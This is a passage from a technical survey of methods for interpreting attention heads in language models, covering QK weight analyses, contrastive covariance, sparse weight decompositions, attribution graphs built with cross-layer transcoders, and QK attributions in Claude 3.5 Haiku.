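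The second complication is rotary position encoding, which many newer models use. It rotates queries and keys, so the score becomes xᵢᵀQᵀRKxⱼ, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens. The head therefore has a different QK matrix for every distance. Suppose a query and key point in the same direction in a plane that turns by one radian per token. Their contribution is positive at distance zero, but at a distance of three tokens it is multiplied by cos 3, or about −0.99. An entry calculated without the rotation can therefore have the wrong sign for tokens some distance apart. Other planes turn much more slowly and hardly change over short distances.

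Merullo and colleagues say that rotary encoding prevents them from calculating query and key composition scores. Franco, Rohr and colleagues keep a single QK matrix for each head by transforming the residual streams first. This gives exact scores and lets them use singular value decomposition on models such as Pythia and Gemma. But it moves the dependence on position from the matrix to the streams, so the same feature corresponds to different directions at different positions in the text.

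## Which features a trained head matches

The rows and columns of a QK matrix stand for dimensions of the residual stream, which have no labels. To derive a statement such as "a request for fruit matches the name of a fruit" from the matrix, a researcher needs one direction for the query and another for the key. The weights then give the strength of the match, but they don't show which directions to try.

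Early attempts took the directions from sparse dictionaries. In 2024, Ge and colleagues split attention scores into contributions from pairs of SAE features, and Wynrow and Sharkey trained a sparse mask that picks out matching features in the space of queries and keys. Later methods compare prompts that differ in one respect, search the weights for rules, or break the weight matrices into parts.

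### Contrasting matches with mismatches

Lee and colleagues start from a feature they already have in mind, and collect queries and keys from a trained head. For each query q they take two keys. One, k⁺, has the same value of the feature as the query, and the other, k⁻, has a different value. Ideally the two keys are alike in every other way. They then calculate

ΔC = E[q k⁺ᵀ] − E[q k⁻ᵀ],

where E is the average over many examples. Each average is a table with a row for every dimension of the query and a column for every dimension of the key. Patterns that have nothing to do with the match appear in both tables and cancel. Lee and colleagues call ΔC a contrastive covariance, although they don't subtract the means as one would for an ordinary covariance.

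Suppose the feature is a code of three numbers, each +1 or −1. The query and the matching key both carry the code z, and the average of zzᵀ is the identity matrix. The mismatched key carries z′, chosen at random from the other seven codes. The eight codes sum to zero, so the average of zz′ᵀ is −1/7 times the identity. The difference between the two averages is 8/7 times the identity, which has three equally strong components. The head's weights can rotate and stretch these components but can't add a fourth.

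Singular value decomposition splits ΔC into a sum of components σuvᵀ. The directions u span the part of query space that carries the feature, and the directions v span the matching part of key space. Lee and colleagues estimate the feature's rank by counting how many components make up 99% of the sum of the squared singular values.

The diagonal entries of ΔC sum to the average amount by which a match raises the attention score, up to a constant scale factor. Each component contributes σ(u·v) to that sum, so a component with a large σ adds nothing on average if u and v are at right angles. A large σ shows that queries and keys vary together, but a researcher still has to check whether that variation affects where the head attends.

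The calculation uses the queries and keys that the head's weights produce, rather than the QK matrix itself, so the result depends on the prompts as well as the head.

### A test with known answers

To check the method, Lee and colleagues trained single heads on a task whose features they had designed. The head receives 16 vectors, each containing one of ten labels and two independent codes. It also receives a selector, which contains the same two codes as one of the 16 vectors but encodes them with different random matrices. The head has to attend to the matching vector and output its label. Most heads reached 99% accuracy. The exception was a version with continuous codes and an 8-dimensional head, which reached about 85%.

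When the head had enough dimensions to fit both codes together, the method recovered the length of each. For a code of three binary numbers, the queries and keys clustered at the same eight corners of a cube along the recovered directions.

Lee and colleagues then swapped the recovered part of the correct key with the same part of another key. Swapping the parts for both codes moved all the attention to the other key's position. Swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention, except when the codes nearly filled the head and the swap therefore replaced almost the entire key.

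The test also exposed two problems. Heads with enough dimensions treated the numbers in a code as separate features, each matching its own counterpart, while the method returned the whole code as one subspace. The method finds the unit the researcher defined, which may not be the unit the head uses. When a head had too few dimensions, it squeezed the codes into overlapping ones, so numbers from one code interacted with numbers from the other and the method recovered the wrong ranks. The method's value depends heavily on how often this happens in real models, which Lee and colleagues leave open.

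### Categories and boxes in language models

Lee and colleagues then studied two language models with downloadable weights, Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. They started with heads that pick items of a requested category out of a list. Each of their 2,000 prompts listed items from several categories and then requested one. They chose the three heads that attended most selectively to items in the requested category. For each category, they compared the keys of items that belonged to it with the keys of items that didn't.

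Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each gave a ΔC of rank 1. This may partly result from how ΔC is constructed. If every prompt that asks for fruit produces nearly the same query, ΔC is close to the outer product of that query and the difference between the average fruit key and the average of the other keys, which has rank 1.

The interventions are better evidence. On 1,000 test prompts, Lee and colleagues swapped the keys' components in the five-dimensional space spanned by the categories. Attention moved between categories, for example from fruits to animals, far more than when they swapped components in a random five-dimensional space. Some attention did not move, so these heads also use features that the five contrasts missed.

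The second case is binding, which is how a model keeps track of which things belong together. In the prompt, the hat is in Box O, the jam is in Box Z, and so on for nine objects, and the model has to name the box that holds the jam. Earlier research found that models use at least two methods. They can match the object's identity or its position in the list, so that the second object leads to the second box.

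Lee and colleagues used a separate contrast for each method. To test for order, they shuffled the same nine objects from prompt to prompt but always asked about the same one, so any difference between the right box and the others had to come from order. To test for identity, they kept the list and changed the object in the question, then compared the box that answered the original question with the box that answered the new one. They used 3,000 prompts and studied nine heads that attended to the right box at least 30% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

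The order subspace usually had 2 or 3 dimensions and the identity subspace 9 or 10. These ranks levelled off as the researchers added objects, so the identity subspace doesn't simply assign one dimension to each object. Swapping either the order or the identity part of the keys moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same ranks had a negligible effect. The order test used objects that weren't in the questions used to build the contrast, which suggests that the subspace represents order in general.

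These subspaces can also help explain a single score. Because the score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues split each query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder, and calculated what each contributed. In one example, the identity part contributed more than the order part, though the identity subspace is also larger. The order part somewhat raised the score of one wrong box, and the identity part somewhat raised that of another. These errors are easy to miss after the softmax. Where the subspaces overlap, the split depends on which one the researcher removes first.

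The method needs no training and only a few thousand prompts. But the researcher has to think of the feature first, so it works better for testing a guess about what a head matches than for discovering everything it matches.

### Rules for when a feature is active

Friedman and colleagues searched more broadly, using SAE features that no one had chosen in advance. Their skip-trigram rules for GPT-2 small combine two scores calculated from the weights. The first is the attention score of a query feature and a key feature, which is their entry in the head's QK table. The second is the key feature's value score, which measures how strongly the head turns that feature into a particular output feature. A pair counts as a rule only if both scores are positive.

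One rule covers most of the examples for the output feature for "then" after "If", because "If" has the highest value score (0.139) and "then" is the query feature that matches it best (0.132). Another first-layer feature responds to text about cars and needs many rules, with "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" on the key side and words such as "cruise" and "seat" on the query side. This longer list is still readable because each rule works independently.

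The input SAE has 24,576 features, so each head has about 604 million possible feature pairs. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 key features with the highest value scores and the 100 query features that best matched each of them, leaving 10,000 pairs for each output feature. They ranked these pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by measuring how sensitive the output feature was to each pair on a small set of texts. Using fewer rules, the text-based ranking identified more of the cases where the output feature was active, but it also produced more false positives.

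False alarms were probably more common than the test showed. The inactive examples were random texts, which rarely resemble the ones that activate a feature, so rules that were much too broad could still pass. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours catching active cases over avoiding false alarms. They also counted precision as perfect when a set of rules predicted no active cases.

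A deeper problem is that each rule considers only one pair of features, while the head adds up all the pairs before it attends. Suppose "If" and "then" contribute +3 to a score, and a pair of position features contributes −3 when the two words are far apart. The rule holds for nearby words but fails for distant ones, although the table entries are the same in both cases. Several weak pairs can also add up to a strong match that no single rule would predict. Friedman and colleagues say that describing such balances in an interpretable way will take further research.

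The search also assumes that the head copies the same features that attract its attention. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an output feature that is active when the previous token is an adjective. The head would find the previous token by its position, then copy information about its meaning. Because the search starts from key features with high value scores, it could easily drop the position feature before considering any pairs.

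Competition between positions causes further errors. Of the texts that matched a rule, 5% to 25% also contained a distractor. In the web-address example, "twitter" has a value score of −0.007, so it has almost no direct effect on the output. It acts as a distractor because it matches "com" more strongly than "://" does (0.097 against 0.079).

Counting also works through competition for attention. If each occurrence of a word has the same score as the token at the start of the text, and nothing else attracts attention, one occurrence gets half the attention, two together get two thirds and three get three quarters. One first-layer feature tended to be more active when "games" appeared several times, which a rule that records only whether a word is present can't describe.

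### Splitting the query and key weights

A head's weights may not divide up in the same way as SAE features. Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire used their decomposition method to split all 24 attention and MLP matrices of their small language model into rank-one pieces. Training aimed to ensure that the pieces an input didn't need could be removed in any combination, including those chosen to do the most damage. About 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces were in use, and a typical token needed 205.

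Each query piece reads one direction r in the residual stream and writes a vector w into a head's query space. A key piece does the same with r′ and w′. The head's QK matrix is then a sum over pairs of pieces:

S = Σ r(w·w′)r′ᵀ.

The number w·w′ is an entry in a table whose rows and columns are pieces. The second layer (numbered 1 in the paper) used 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, so each head has only 720 pairs. Because the model uses rotary encoding, each pair has a different strength at each distance. Bushnaq and colleagues also needed text to determine whether a pair usually raises or lowers the score.

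The largest query piece and the largest key piece were active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. In several heads, their interaction was strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Removing this query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces changed average attention little. Together, the two pieces seem to perform a single previous-token operation across these heads.

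The interaction between "to be" and "it" depends more on the text. The query piece responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it usually affects the model's output only when "it", "there" or "here" came before. After "she" or "they", the key side usually has no strong match. One key piece responds to "it", and a second responds mainly to "there" and less to "here" and "it". The match is crude, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The evidence for this interaction is its strength and estimates of when each piece affects the output, which is weaker than the direct ablation for the previous-token pair.

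The pieces also don't fully account for the model. The researchers searched for the most damaging way to remove pieces marked as unneeded. After 20 steps of searching, the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero if they agree, was 0.83. After 160 steps, it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but a rise this steep suggests that some of the removed pieces do matter.

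### A familiar task, one component at a time

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tied each part of a weight matrix to a feature. They trained a sparse dictionary on the residual stream together with a set of rank-one weight components. A component is active only when its feature is, and the active components must reproduce the matrix's output. They decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small into 6,144 components each.

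Cao and colleagues then returned to the prompt about Mary and John, and looked for the components behind the attention of each known head.

| Head | Where it attends | Query component | Key component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token (layer 3, head 0) | Second "John" to the first | "John" | "John" |
| Previous-token (layer 4, head 11) | "went" to "John" | Follows a name | A name |
| Induction (layer 5, head 5) | Second "John" to "went" | A name | Follows a name |
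| Inhibition (layer 8, head 6) | Final "to" to the second "John" | A preposition | A name or pronoun, especially a repeated one |
| Mover (layer 9, head 6) | Final "to" to "Mary" | Prepositions and verbs linked to a person | A name |

In each head, deleting the components from the weights weakened the attention pattern or moved the attention elsewhere, and in the induction head it removed the pattern entirely. Deleting a query component removes its interactions with every key component, not just the one it is paired with. Cao and colleagues measured how these deletions changed each head's attention, which doesn't establish how much the pairs matter to the final answer.

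The previous-token head shows why ranking pairs by size can mislead. The four largest contributions to its attention from "went" to "John" came from components that were active on every token of the prompt except the first. But deleting the smaller components for names and for words that follow names changed this attention the most. This is probably because components active almost everywhere raise many scores together, and the softmax output doesn't change when all scores rise equally.

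The components are also too general to fully explain what the heads do. "And" follows a name in this sentence just as "went" does, so a match between "a name" and "follows a name" can't by itself explain why the induction head attends to "went". Cao and colleagues looked for a component meaning "the token after John" and found none. They also found no component specific to Mary in the mover head, only output components that promoted women's names and suppressed men's. Those are enough to separate Mary from John but wouldn't separate Mary from Susan. The analysis covers one prompt, so it doesn't show what the mechanism does when both names are women's.

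Cao and colleagues report that, in larger models, their method's components are easier to interpret than those from Goodfire's method. They tested this by asking a language model to spot which of five examples came from a different component. For components from Qwen-3-8B, it succeeded 57% of the time with their method and 22% with Goodfire's, compared with 20% for guessing. The comparison included no query or key matrices, so it is only indirect evidence about attention scores.

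### Sparse factors, with much less data

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, so each unit between them reads from a few input dimensions and writes to a few output dimensions. They decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small this way. They used about 4 million tokens of text to decide which errors mattered most, whereas Friedman and colleagues trained their output SAEs on 2 billion tokens.

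Yan and colleagues took the 16 query units and 16 key units that wrote most strongly into each head, and calculated the interaction for each of the 256 pairs. They tested the five strongest pairs from each of the 144 heads on three prompts, 2,160 tests in all. They present the clearest result, from head 3 of layer 9 on the text "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked". The sparse version of the head attended almost as the original did, with an average KL divergence of 0.04. The chosen pair lowered the score of "When" and raised the scores of most later words.

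Removing the query unit shifted attention sharply back to "When". The average divergence rose to 2.5, and one attention share changed by 0.775. This agrees with the pair's calculated contribution, but the ablation removed the unit's interactions with all key units, so it doesn't isolate the pair's effect. One success chosen from 2,160 tests also can't show how often the largest entries identify important interactions. Yan and colleagues don't say what either unit represents, so although the sparse connection is easier to trace than a dense one, its meaning remains unknown.

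### Too many pairs, and features that come from data

All these methods have to handle a number of pairs that quadruples when the number of features doubles. One head in the decomposition by Cao and colleagues has 6,144 components on each side, which makes 37.7 million possible pairs. Only a few of these matter on a single prompt, but a general description of the head has to cover them all.

Researchers usually discard small entries early. Friedman and colleagues kept about one pair in 60,000 for each output feature. This is necessary in practice, but it can go wrong, as shown by the previous-token head and the earlier finding that components with the smallest singular values often determine where a head attends. A better filter would rank pairs by how much they change the differences between competing positions, but researchers need text to know which positions compete.

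The 720 pairs found by Bushnaq and colleagues are more encouraging, because a person could read them all. But the list is short partly because some of the pieces are very general. Most attention scores in that layer involve at least one piece that is active on nearly every token, and such a piece reveals little about what the head matches. The description also loses information. When the researchers weighted every piece by its estimated importance, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.99, a loss that the original model had reached after 9.4% of its training compute.

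The methods also differ in what they need besides the weights.

| Method | Source of the features | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance (Lee and colleagues) | The researcher's hypothesis | 2,000 to 3,000 purpose-written prompts |
| Attention rules (Friedman and colleagues) | SAEs before and after the head | 2 billion tokens for the output SAEs |
| Goodfire's decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues) | Weight pieces trained to be removable | Text from the Pile, a large public dataset |
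| Feature-linked components (Cao and colleagues) | A dictionary trained with the components | 2 billion tokens in the single-matrix comparisons |
| Sparse factors (Yan and colleagues) | Sparse connections between dimensions | About 4 million tokens |

After any of these steps, a researcher can calculate an interaction from the weights and apply it to new text. As with bilinear layers, though, gaps in the data can leave entries missing from the table.

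Yan and colleagues also tried a version of their method that uses no data and approximates the weights as closely as possible. With a quarter as many nonzero weights as the original matrix, the data-free version had an error of 37% in the weights, compared with 42% for the version that used text. Yet the version that used text predicted the next token better at such high sparsity, because it was more accurate on real activations. They tested the data-free version only on an MLP matrix, so it is unknown how well it would recover the matches of an attention head.

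## The case for attribution graphs of single inputs

The number of possible pairs is much less of a problem on a single input, because most features are inactive. Anthropic's largest dictionary for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which form about 450 trillion pairs. An average token activates only 235 features, which form 27,495 pairs at that position. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the inactive features when they draw an attribution graph.

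Every feature in an attribution graph was active on the prompt, so the graph leaves out interference weights between features that are never active together. Researchers can suppress any of these features, run the model again, and check whether the effect matches the graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs and these suppression tests to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, whereas the bilinear language models that Pearce and colleagues analysed were built for research.

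### Replacing the MLP layers

Ameisen and colleagues start by training a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but can add to the output of the MLP in that layer and in every later one. If x(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ and E(ℓ) is the encoder matrix, the feature activations are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ)),

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features in that layer and all earlier ones write there:

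ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ D(k→ℓ) a(k), with k running from 1 to ℓ.

D(k→ℓ) holds the decoder vectors that features of layer k use for layer ℓ. Training reduces the difference between ŷ and the real output, while a penalty keeps most features inactive.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths in these graphs because each feature can write to many layers. Models often strengthen the same information across several layers, and ordinary transcoders represent this as a chain of similar features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, which cross-layer transcoders reduced to features in the first layer. With 10 million features of each kind, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps for cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 for ordinary ones.

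However, the shortcut may not exist in the original model. With ordinary transcoders, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. If the model works that way, the cross-layer transcoder produces the right output by a different mechanism.

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder also changes what the model predicts. For an 18-layer research model, the version with 10 million features predicted the same next token as the original on half the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

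### Building and pruning a graph

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct these errors instead of accepting them.

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, the numbers its normalisation steps divide by, and the gap between each MLP output and the transcoder's estimate.
2. They build a local replacement model for this prompt. It keeps the recorded attention patterns and divisors fixed, and adds the gaps back as constants.
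3. They draw a node for every active feature at every position, every token embedding, every gap (an "error node"), and the most likely next tokens.
4. They calculate the edges between the nodes.
5. They remove the nodes and edges that matter least to the output.

Once attention and normalisation are fixed, only linear operations lie between one feature and the next. Each edge is therefore the source feature's activation times a weight, as in the transcoder circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues. The weight sums over all routes between the two features that don't pass through another feature. For a single decoder vector d and the target's encoder vector e, the direct route contributes the virtual weight e·d. A route through one attention head contributes Aᵢⱼ eᵀMd, where Aᵢⱼ is the recorded attention share and M is the head's OV matrix. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the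 threshold. If a feature receives +2.0 and +0.9 from two earlier features and −0.4 from an error node, its input is 2.5.

On the prompt under study, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model because its error terms add back whatever the features fail to reconstruct. This match is no evidence for the features, since even a useless dictionary would produce it.

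An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Different thresholds gave the following graphs for a prompt that asks the model to finish an acronym. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that the graph accounts for.

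| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group related features by hand, such as three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. The diagrams in their case studies therefore depend partly on human judgement.

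### How much of the computation a graph covers

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged with more weight on influential nodes.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and that feature gets 75% of its input from a token and 25% from another error node. The replacement score here is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, the share of influence that traces back to the token. Completeness is a weighted average of the two non-error shares, 80% and 75%, or about 0.78. The replacement score tends to fall further below completeness as the chain gets longer.

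With 10 million features, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while ordinary transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78. These figures are for the 18-layer research model and shouldn't be applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder had almost twice the reconstruction error (21.7% against 11.5%).

A replacement score of 0.61 means that 39% of the influence starts in error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. On unusual prompts the share can be much higher. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness because explanations would be especially useful for odd prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

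Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, report higher scores, about 0.8 and 0.95, for openly available cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The models differ, so the scores don't show that these transcoders are better. The paper also shows that outside researchers can use the method with a modest amount of compute. Training the Llama transcoder took 17 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors.

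Researchers also disagree about how much transcoders add. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly beat the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) made a similar comparison on 30 prompts, with equal numbers of active units. In the practical range of 10 to 100 active units, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. The paper's subtitle makes the stronger claim that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". Including all the neurons gives a replacement score of 1.0, because no error is left over, so a high score means little without the number of active units.

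### Checking the graph by intervention

For the sum 36 + 59, the attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has parallel paths. One combines the final digits 6 and 9 into a sum ending in 5, while others estimate the size of the answer. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature group for "ends in 6". The final-digit path weakened, the size estimates stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 is the final digit of 9 + 9, and the tens digit is still correct. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers.

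The results support the separation into paths, but the interventions are lenient tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually change whole groups of features, often push them to negative values instead of zero, and choose the range of layers where the effect is greatest. Because they also keep attention fixed, the immediate effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from how they calculated the edge, so the real test is whether the later effects are as expected.

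For a broader check, they removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the later features changed. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graphs. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the graphs are fairly good at showing which effects are larger than others.

They are much worse at predicting the size of distant effects. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors compounded over later layers, far more in the size of the effects than in their direction, and larger dictionaries did worse. A possible reason is that the original model divides a larger residual stream by a larger number,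 which limits the effect of a change, while the local replacement model keeps the normalisation fixed and so has no such limit.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that checking whether a transcoder's outputs match the model's is only a behavioural test, which can't distinguish two mechanisms that behave alike. Interventions on the original model partly answer this objection because they can show that a proposed step has no effect. But they still work through the transcoder's features, which may not be the units the model uses. The prompt-specific circuits of Franco and colleagues avoid this particular problem because they need no replacement model.

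### When inactive features matter

The argument for studying one input assumes that inactive features don't help explain the output. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which familiar names suppress, are a counterexample. When a question is about Michael Jordan, the model answers partly because these features are off, but a graph of active features leaves them out. Researchers found the mechanism by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, for whom the features were active.

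Ameisen and colleagues expect such comparisons to be essential in future work. They can also add an inactive feature to a graph if they suspect it is important. But this requires a hypothesis in advance, so the method loses one of its main advantages over searching for a preselected feature.

The number of active features also depends on the dictionary. *DifFRACT* (2026) used transcoders to trace image-generating models. With the same sparsity penalty, a token in the image part of one model activated 137 to 584 features, depending on the layer, while a token in another model activated 867 to 2,986. The penalty had less effect on the second model because its feature activations were smaller. The sparsity of a graph therefore depends partly on how researchers trained the transcoder.

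### What fixed attention leaves out

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The original attribution graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to this prediction. The edge is accurate but unhelpful, because it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, the graph shows what each head copied but not why it attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this made their graphs "essentially useless".

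Kamath and colleagues recover the reason by splitting the attention score. They use SAEs trained on the residual stream, which rewrite the streams at the query position i and the key position j as

xᵢ = Σₘ aₘfₘ + b + rᵢ and xⱼ = Σₙ cₙfₙ + b + rⱼ.

Here fₘ and fₙ are feature directions, aₘ and cₙ are their activations at the two positions, b is the SAE's bias, and rᵢ and rⱼ are the parts it failed to reconstruct. Putting both into the attention score gives

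xᵢᵀSxⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ aₘcₙ(fₘᵀSfₙ) + terms that involve b or r.

With 50 active features on each side, the score is the exact sum of 2,500 feature-pair terms and 204 other terms. Researchers then list the terms by size. A bias term may also show that a head tends to attend to names whatever the query contains.

The term fₘᵀSfₙ is an entry in the head's table of feature interactions, so when we compute a QK attribution, we read the weights, but only for a single input.

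Normalisation and rotary position encoding complicate the formula. Kamath and colleagues replace normalisation with a linear approximation at the current input, and say that the method extends to all the common types of attention they know of. Competition between positions is a harder problem, because they can split every position's score into positive and negative contributions, but a researcher still has to identify by hand which contributions kept the head from attending elsewhere.

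### Finding the heads behind an edge

Before splitting a score, researchers need to know which heads carried the information. This is very difficult in graphs built with transcoders, including cross-layer transcoders, because two features may be many layers apart, and information can pass through a head or skip attention at each layer. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 options at each layer, which makes 2,197 routes across three layers and about 138 billion across ten, not counting the positions along the way.

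Kamath and colleagues therefore place feature nodes at every layer, so that an edge can pass through only one attention layer. They call this checkpointing. An edge between neighbouring layers then has three parts, carried by attention, by the MLP, and by the residual stream itself. If feature s at position j has activation aₛ and direction vₛ, and feature t at position i has aₜ and vₜ, the attention part is

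Σₕ aₛaₜ(vₜᵀMₕvₛ)Aₕ(i, j),

where Mₕ is the OV matrix of head h and Aₕ(i, j) is the attention it pays from i to j. Each head's term is its head loading. Suppose both activations are 1. A head with an OV connection of 0.5 and an attention share of 0.9 has a loading of 0.45. Another head with a connection of 2 but an attention share of 0.01 has a loading of only 0.02, although its weight is four times as large.

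The researchers tried other types of checkpoint, including SAEs on the output of each attention layer, but settled on SAEs on the residual stream because the alternatives accumulated larger errors across layers. Without transcoders, however, the edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, so those parts of the graph may be hard to interpret or may depend heavily on the exact prompt.

### Aunt Sally

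Kamath and colleagues found that, in the heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt, the queries match any name and, more specifically, the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads bring the information that Sally is an aunt to the "Sally" token. The attention scores of these earlier heads come mostly from "first name" features on the query side and "title before a name" features on the key side, which respond to words such as "Aunt" and "Mr."

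This resembles the two steps of an induction head, but the match depends on meaning as well as on the preceding token. Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, which must matter when a text names several aunts.

To test the explanation, they chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads calculate their attention scores. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". This is good evidence that the match causes the prediction, because the features could still affect everything else in the model.

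The experiment needed so many heads probably because other heads compensate. When some heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers may start attending to it. When the experiment held the attention of all other heads fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough. An explanation based on one head would therefore miss much of the mechanism.

Several feature matches can also operate at once. If the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later reaches "Aunt Mary", the query feature for "Mary" matches a key feature for "the token after Mary". Separately, the features for names of aunts and uncles match each other. The cross terms between these two matches are weak, so the table of contributions has a rank of at least 2. Kamath and colleagues found other matches and call even this account a dramatic oversimplification.

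### A multiple-choice question

Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The original graph linked the answer "B" directly to the letter B in the question, but didn't show how the model had chosen it. Ameisen and colleagues guessed that the model attended to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature there, but they couldn't test this with their method.

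The QK attributions supported the guess. "Correct answer" features on the key side interacted with the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Another interaction strengthened this tendency when the text called for a multiple-choice answer.

Kamath and colleagues then reduced the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. In further tests, they also added these features to the tokens of option A or C. They regard the resulting changes in the model's answer as confirmation.

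The analysis shows how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but explains little about how it came to mark 1945 as correct. The graph links the "correct answer" features to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hide the connections between tokens.

### Concordance and discordance heads

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found two sets of attention heads that check the match directly, with colour features on the query side and banana features on the key side. They had expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this.

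| Pair | Score of concordance heads | Score of discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Raised | Lowered |
| Red and banana | Lowered | Raised |

When a concordance head attends to "banana", its OV matrix maps the features there to a feature for plausible properties, which leads to "yes". A discordance head produces a feature for statements that don't fit, which leads to "no". The features on "banana" were much the same in both versions of the question, so a graph with fixed attention would not show why the answers were opposite.

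In the yellow version, the researchers added a "red" feature to these heads' queries and reduced a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from yes to no. Scaling the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. Changing a "no" to a "yes" required a stronger intervention, perhaps because several checks have to succeed before the model answers yes.

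The same heads seem to check arithmetic. For the claim that 18 + 5 = 23, a feature for numbers five apart matched the "5", which raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores. Changing the "5" to "6" reversed both effects. Again, there was no clear evidence that the model had first calculated the sum.

The difference between concordance and discordance heads is partly visible in the weights, without any features. The eigenvalues of the QK matrix are mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads. When a query and a key share an eigenvector, they raise the attention score if its eigenvalue is positive and lower it if it is negative. The signs therefore fit concordance heads attending to matches and discordance heads attending to mismatches.

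Here a pattern from single prompts agrees with a property of the whole matrix, which is rare and makes the explanation more credible. But the eigenvalues alone wouldn't have identified these heads, because heads that detect repeated tokens should also have mostly positive eigenvalues. The signs of the eigenvalues also don't show that yellow goes with bananas. Kamath and colleagues needed the graphs to find the heads and the features to learn what the heads compare.

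### Replacing attention as well

Researchers can replace the attention layers in the same way as the MLP layers, instead of splitting the scores of the model's own heads. Anthropic tried replacing attention layers early on. An April 2025 update in its Transformer Circuits Thread describes the results as "always somewhat messy", most likely because the training was poorly tuned. The team turned to simpler experiments.

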